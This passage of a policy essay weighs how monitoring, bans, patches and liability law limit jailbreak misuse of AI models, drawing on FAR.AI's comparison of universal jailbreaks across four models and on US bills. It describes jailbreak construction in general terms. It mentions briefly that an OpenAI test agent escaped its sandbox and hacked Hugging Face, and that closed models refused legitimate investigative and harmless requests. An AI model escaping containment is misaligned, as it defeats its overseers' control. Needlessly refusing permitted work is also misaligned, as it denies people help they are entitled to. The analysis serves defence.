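Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their versions from before safety training. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, and 86 per cent of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider set of test sizes, 72 per cent of the forecasts of the worst request were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a test that records only successes and failures would often give no estimate.

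A more serious limit of the method for crowds is that a language model wrote all the requests in the same way, and the simulated attackers never changed their approach after a refusal. The forecasts therefore cover the chance that a crowd gets lucky with more attempts of the same kind, but not the chance that a skilled person invents a new kind.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts of a similar kind on 7,725 requests, 30 per cent of which served as the test set. The larger set was only a little over twice the size of the smaller, so the forecasts did not have to extrapolate far. The requests consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 originals and were split at random, so both sets probably contained versions of most originals. That makes the forecast much easier than predicting what strangers will ask after a release.

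### How monitoring, bans and patches change the rule

So far nothing has happened to an attacker who failed. If the developer monitors its model and bans suspicious accounts, an attacker can no longer make unlimited attempts. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban. Each attempt then ends the matter with a success, with probability q, or with a ban, with probability (1 − q)d. Otherwise, the attacker tries again. The chance that success comes before the ban is

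q / (q + (1 − q)d).

The table uses q = 1.4 per cent and assumes that the accounts succeed or fail independently.

| Chance of a ban after a failed attempt | Success with one account | Success with 10 accounts | Success with 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 12% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 3% | 24% | 94% |

If the developer doesn't ban accounts, attackers can succeed just by continuing to try. Bans limit how many attempts each account can make, so attackers' chances depend on how many accounts they can get. Bans therefore help more if new accounts are expensive or hard to get, for example because the developer checks its customers' identities.

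They also protect much better when each attacker has to succeed separately than when one success serves everyone. With a 10 per cent chance of a ban, a hundred people with one account each would produce about 12 successful attackers instead of a hundred. But if one success is enough for all of them, the crowd still succeeds almost every time. Fultz and Grossklags use a similar calculation for fines, in which someone who makes k attacks gets caught with probability 1 − (1 − p꜀)^k, so the risk grows with each attack. An attacker who copies a published jailbreak needs few attempts and largely avoids that risk.

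A shared jailbreak calls for a patch. Suppose that attackers find new jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of λ a day, and that the developer blocks each one T days after its discovery. If the discoveries are independent, the share of the time in which at least one jailbreak works is

1 − e^(−λT).

If attackers find one jailbreak a month on average and each patch takes three days, a working jailbreak exists about 10 per cent of the time. If each patch takes a month, the figure is 63 per cent. Without patches, the first jailbreak keeps working for everyone indefinitely. The best-shot rule still applies with patching, but each jailbreak eventually stops working, so the crowd has to keep finding new ones. Halving the time to a patch helps exactly as much as halving the rate of discovery.

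Whether a patch also slows discovery depends on how many weaknesses remain. If the weaknesses are as numerous as Anderson's bugs, removing one barely changes λ. Blocking a whole family of jailbreaks can reduce λ considerably.

Publicity also affects T. A jailbreak that spreads across the internet is easier for the developer to notice, and the UK AI Security Institute mentions bounty programmes as one way to find and defend against common attacks in circulation. A jailbreak that its finder keeps secret may last much longer, but it helps only that person. Good monitoring can therefore push attackers to stop sharing jailbreaks, which moves them away from the best-shot case and towards the one in which each attacker must find their own.

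All of this requires the developer to run the model on its own computers. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run a copy without an account that could be banned, and can switch off any monitoring. The developer can't patch these copies either, as the UK AI Security Institute points out, so a jailbreak that works on a published model keeps working on them. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

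## When the least protected model matters to everyone

Bans, patches and classifiers protect only the model they are applied to. If one model refuses an attacker, they can try another company's model or download one that nobody monitors. In July 2026 FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used this to draw the strong conclusion that "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", which applies the weakest-link rule to the whole market. The quotation is the subtitle of its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

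### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. Some blocks carry the harmful request, and others support it, for example by giving the model a persona or encoding the text. The blocks can be combined in over 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500.

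The attacks were tested on requests for help in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. Each domain had 72 requests, half of them technical questions with no stated motive and half openly malicious. An attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of a further 24. Attacks that passed both stages were tested on all 72, and those that worked on at least 75 per cent counted as universal jailbreaks.

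| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The cost is the average amount an attacker who already had FAR.AI's toolkit would spend before a random search found a universal jailbreak. It doesn't include the work of building the toolkit. For Fable 5 and Sol, $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. Even after a thousand failures, it's possible that a few attacks in every thousand would work, so the true cost could be anywhere above that figure.

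The gap is probably real. The automated graders agreed with human reviewers on 89 per cent of a sample of 600 answers, and most of their errors were successful jailbreaks they missed, so the counts are more likely too low than too high. Fable 5 and Sol also ran the first round at a medium reasoning setting, which usually makes a model easier to jailbreak, while Grok and Gemini ran at their highest settings. *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), from the security company F5, also ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last.

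But the attacks that Fable 5 and Sol withstood were all fixed. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack after seeing the model's response, because these cost too much to run at this scale. According to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, a determined expert needs weeks to break Anthropic's or OpenAI's safeguards.

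The two models that broke resisted attacks better in some domains than in others. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. Gemini was also much more robust on biology than on chemical, nuclear or explosive weapons. Gleave attributes this to developers starting with biology and concentrating their voluntary commitments there. The weaker results elsewhere may therefore reflect developers' priorities more than their ability. He says FAR.AI has reported similar jailbreaks to two developers, and one treated the problem as an emergency while the other replied that it wasn't on the roadmap.

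FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the results. A model meets it if no known or easily found attack of the tested kinds can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, though the model may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Timm and colleagues recommend defences that other developers already use, such as monitoring the model's reasoning and adding independent filters for requests and answers, so a model that fails the standard lacks protection its developer could have provided. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard for models they buy.

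The four models have since had successors, and safeguards still differ. In November 2026, Gray Swan reported a break rate for chemical weapons that was about four times as high for Gemini 4 Neon as for GPT-6.2 Astra. That ratio isn't comparable with FAR.AI's dollar figures, because the two organisations used different attacks and measures.

### Whether another model will do

An attacker will switch to the least protected model only if its help is good enough. Let gᵢ be what model i's help is worth to the attacker and kᵢ the effort needed to break its safeguards, measured in the same units. The attacker chooses the model with the largest gᵢ − kᵢ, or gives up if gᵢ − kᵢ is not positive for any model. If every model's help is worth the same, the attacker chooses the one with the lowest kᵢ, and FAR.AI's claim is exactly right.

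Now suppose a strong model's help is worth $50,000 to the attacker and a weaker model's help is worth $10,000. Breaking the strong model costs $14,000 and breaking the weaker one costs $300.

| Cost of breaking the strong model | Cost of breaking the weaker model | Gain from the strong model | Gain from the weaker model | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $14,000 | $300 | $36,000 | $9,700 | Strong model |
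| $14,000 | $14,000 | $36,000 | −$4,000 | Strong model |
| $45,000 | $300 | $5,000 | $9,700 | Weaker model |
| $45,000 | $14,000 | $5,000 | −$4,000 | Strong model |
| $55,000 | $14,000 | −$5,000 | −$4,000 | Gives up |

Here, bringing only the weaker model up to standard does not affect this attacker, while better safeguards on the strong model deny the attacker that model's more valuable help. The fourth row shows that once the strong model costs $45,000 to break, protecting the weaker model sends the attacker back to the strong one. Each model therefore needs enough protection to make its own help unprofitable.

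Evidence from cybersecurity suggests that attackers often have alternatives. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a test by Scale AI, which employs its authors and sells such testing to AI developers and other clients. In September 2026, Scale sent six models 1,849 human-written prompts meant to elicit help with cyberattacks. Another language model judged the answers, counting an answer as a violation if it served an attack and was specific enough to act on.

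The leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44 per cent of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16 per cent, and the best two stayed under 1 per cent. Each prompt was a single message, so the figures don't measure how the models would respond to someone who kept trying.

FAR.AI's comparison probably understates how weak the weakest available model is, because the first version of the leaderboard doesn't cover open-weight models. FAR.AI is still working out a fair standard for them. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose safeguards failed almost every time in *Security Stress Test*, would remain available even if Grok and Gemini met the new standard.

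On some tasks, the alternatives are nearly as capable. BB Arena (2026) runs AI models as agents that try to find and exploit flaws in 100 test websites and interfaces. In late November, Claude Opus 5 solved 22, and Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21 each. An attacker who needed this kind of help would lose little by switching from Opus 5 to either of the others. But Opus 5 isn't Anthropic's strongest model, and one benchmark of web flaws is weak evidence about biology or larger cyberattacks.

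The accuracy of a jailbroken answer also matters, but Timm and colleagues didn't test it. One study that Gleave cites found that jailbreaks could cut a model's accuracy by up to 92 per cent. Daniel Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic later found that this loss nearly disappears in newer models. Developers therefore can't count on a jailbroken model giving inaccurate answers.

Capability leads don't last long either. Gleave estimates that other developers are three to six months behind OpenAI. A strong model's safeguards therefore matter most in the months when nobody else offers the same help. After that, the weakest-link rule fits better, unless the strongest model has moved ahead again.

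Even then, FAR.AI points out, an attacker who goes from model to model may give up, settle for something less harmful or attract attention before finding a vulnerable one. A well-protected model can therefore stop some people whom a weaker model would have helped, though probably not the most determined.

### Who bears the harm

The attacker in the weakest-target game also picks whoever has the least protection, but the attack harms only that target's owner. Some attacks on AI products are like this. If someone tricks one company's AI agent into leaking its customers' files, the customers of better-protected agents are unharmed.

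When someone uses a model to attack a hospital or make a weapon, most of the victims have no connection to the model's developer. The attacker chooses a model as in the weakest-target game, but the public suffers the harm whichever model the attacker chooses. If the models are substitutes, the public's safety depends on the least protected one, as in the weakest-link rule.

The developer's own losses still depend on whether the attacker used its model, because a scandal or lawsuit mainly hurts the company whose model helped. So each company, like the players in that game, wants its model to stay slightly better protected than the least protected one. When a company becomes better protected than a rival, its own risk falls, but the public's may not, because the attacker can use the rival's model instead.

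### Fines, strict liability and due care

The law can make parties pay for harm that they would otherwise ignore. In Varian's analysis, the rule that would bring about the social optimum depends on how the parties' efforts combine. In the earlier example, the server is worth 10 to Firm 1 and 5 to Firm 2, and a unit of effort costs 1 for either firm.

Under total effort, a fine on one firm is enough. It should fall on the firm with the lowest cost of effort and equal the other firm's loss from a failure. With equal costs, a court can choose either firm, so suppose it fines Firm 1 5 whenever the server fails. Firm 1's payoff becomes

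v₁P(x₁ + x₂) − v₂(1 − P(x₁ + x₂)) − c₁x₁.

Firm 1 now loses 15 in total from a failure, so it supplies ln 15, which is the social optimum. The server works 93.3 per cent of the time, and Firm 1 pays the fine one time in fifteen.

The online text of Varian's paper has a plus sign before v₂. That would make the fine a reward for failure and reduce the effort Firm 1 wants from ln 10 to ln 5. The condition Varian derives from the expression, (v₁ + v₂)P′(x₁ + x₂) = c₁, is correct only with a minus sign.

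The fine can also shift the work to the firm that can do it at lower cost. If Firm 2's better engineers reduce its cost to 0.8 per unit of effort, it should do all the work, but without a fine it does none. A fine of 10 for each failure makes Firm 2 supply the optimal effort, and Firm 1 can then stop.

Under strict liability, Firm 1 pays the 5 to Firm 2 instead of to the state, however careful it has been. Firm 1 has the same incentive as before. Firm 2 now gets 5 whether or not the server works, so it makes no effort, as the optimum requires. Varian warns that a larger payment might give Firm 2 a reason to want a failure, and that real failures could attract many plaintiffs who each seek as much compensation as possible.

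Under the weakest-link model, the same rule makes the server fail every time. The server now needs effort from both firms, and Firm 2 still has no reason to make any. Firm 1 therefore has no reason to make an effort either.

Varian's solution is a negligence rule. A court sets a level of due care, and a firm that meets it owes nothing if the server fails. A firm that falls short must pay the other's losses. The court should set due care at the social optimum, which is ln 7.5, or about 2.01 units from each firm.

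Suppose that Firm 1 meets the standard. Without the negligence rule, Firm 2 would cut back to its stand-alone effort of ln 5, because its payoff would rise from 2.32 to 2.39. Under the rule, if it cut back, it would also owe 10 to Firm 1 whenever the server failed, which would happen 20 per cent of the time. Its payoff would fall to 0.39, so it meets the standard too, and the server works 86.7 per cent of the time.

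Varian adds that other equilibria remain under the weakest link, and that the legal standard helps the firms settle on the best one. In this example, only the best one remains. If Firm 2 falls short of the standard and Firm 1 meets it, Firm 1 gets 10 either from a working server or as compensation, which leaves it with 7.99 after paying for its effort. If Firm 1 also fell short, it would have at most 7.39. The same is true of Firm 2, so each firm does best to meet the standard whatever the other does.

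A payment that ignores how careful each firm was can also work if it is exactly the right size. If Firm 2 had to pay 2.5 to Firm 1 after every failure, each firm would lose 7.5 from a failure, and ln 7.5 would be their best equilibrium. The court wouldn't need to measure anyone's effort. But the firm with less at stake would have to compensate the other firm, even if the other firm had been the careless one.

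Strict liability looks more promising for AI misuse than it does for the shared server. It failed there because Firm 2 was both the victim and one of the parties whose effort counted. The public doesn't build the safeguards around AI models, so compensating the victims of an attack wouldn't weaken those safeguards. If investigators can tell which model the attacker used, the developer whose safeguards failed would also be the one to pay. However, a company can't pay more than it has, so the threat of liability is too weak when the possible harm exceeds its assets.

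A due-care standard avoids that problem if a regulator enforces it before anyone is harmed, but someone has to measure the care. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge safeguards or compare them across models. FAR.AI's standard is one candidate. A measure that counted only successful attacks would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduces an index that also credits models for answering harmless requests.

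### What developers promise and what the bills would require

Some developers have already built the weakest-link argument into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little risk if a rival's model was already dangerous.

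In the weakest-link model, the best response to a less careful party is to match it, so the clauses make sense if the rival's model is a full substitute for the company's own. They are harder to justify if the company's model can do things the rival's can't. They also let one careless developer loosen every other developer's commitments. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's limits how far they can fall, but a company could keep that promise with safeguards only slightly better than the worst.

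A legal minimum would remove this dependence on rivals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before the US Congress in early December 2026, none of which has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Minimum standard | Who tests the models |
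|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Models must meet safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models need approval before release | Independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal standard | Independent organisations |

The SAFE AI Act is closest to a due-care rule for the whole market. One sponsor calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which also announces civil penalties for violations. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That clearly fits an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems on its own. It fits less well when a person deliberately jailbreaks a model, so protection against misuse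 would depend mainly on the safety standards.

Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to come into force, several times as long as the lead Gleave estimates, but the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately.

Other proposals rely more on the courts. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a draft House bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Reporting can help outsiders see how careful a developer is, but it doesn't by itself raise the lowest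 level of protection.

FAR.AI signed a September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), that asked for binding standards set by the government and not by AI companies. A developer with strong safeguards might also want a binding minimum, because that would force its rivals to bear similar costs. Anthropic, however, circulated its own draft bill, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

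No US law can reach every model. Gleave expects that if all US developers adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. He thinks the US and China could plausibly agree on common safety standards and enforce them by controlling access to each other's markets. Such an agreement could improve future models, but it wouldn't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

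### Whether to do more than the others

Until such rules exist, a developer has to decide whether to protect its model better than its rivals protect theirs. The argument against doing so is that attackers will switch to other models while honest users lose out. Oathout and colleagues give the example of a port scanner, a program that finds the open entry points on a network, which defenders can then close or criminals can use to get in. If a model refuses to explain port scanners, a software developer loses help, while an attacker finds a more permissive model.

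Strict safeguards can hinder the response to an attack. After one of OpenAI's test agents escaped its sandbox and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI had to use an open-weight model in its investigation, Gleave says, because closed models refused to help.

One argument on the other side is that the most capable model may offer help that attackers can't yet get elsewhere. Another is that safeguards take time to develop. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A developer that waited for its rivals to act would be a year behind when it needed such safeguards.

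One developer's effort can also raise the minimum for everyone. FAR.AI could set its standard where it did because some developers already used the necessary defences, which makes it hard for the others to argue that the standard is unachievable. In the weakest-link case of Varian's model, extra effort is wasted because nobody learns from it and the other party's costs never change. In practice, publishing a defence makes the same protection cheaper for rivals, although they still have to choose to use it.

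The balance differs between domains. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with biological weapons, so a developer can refuse a wide range of related requests without blocking much legitimate use. Gleave mentions, for example, that Fable 5 passed him to an older model when he asked how sake ferments. In cybersecurity, harmful and harmless code look much alike, and coding is a major source of developers' revenue, so broad refusals would block more legitimate work and lose more revenue. The case for acting alone is therefore strongest where a model is ahead of its rivals and refusals block little legitimate use, and weakest for routine hacking help that any open-weight model will give.
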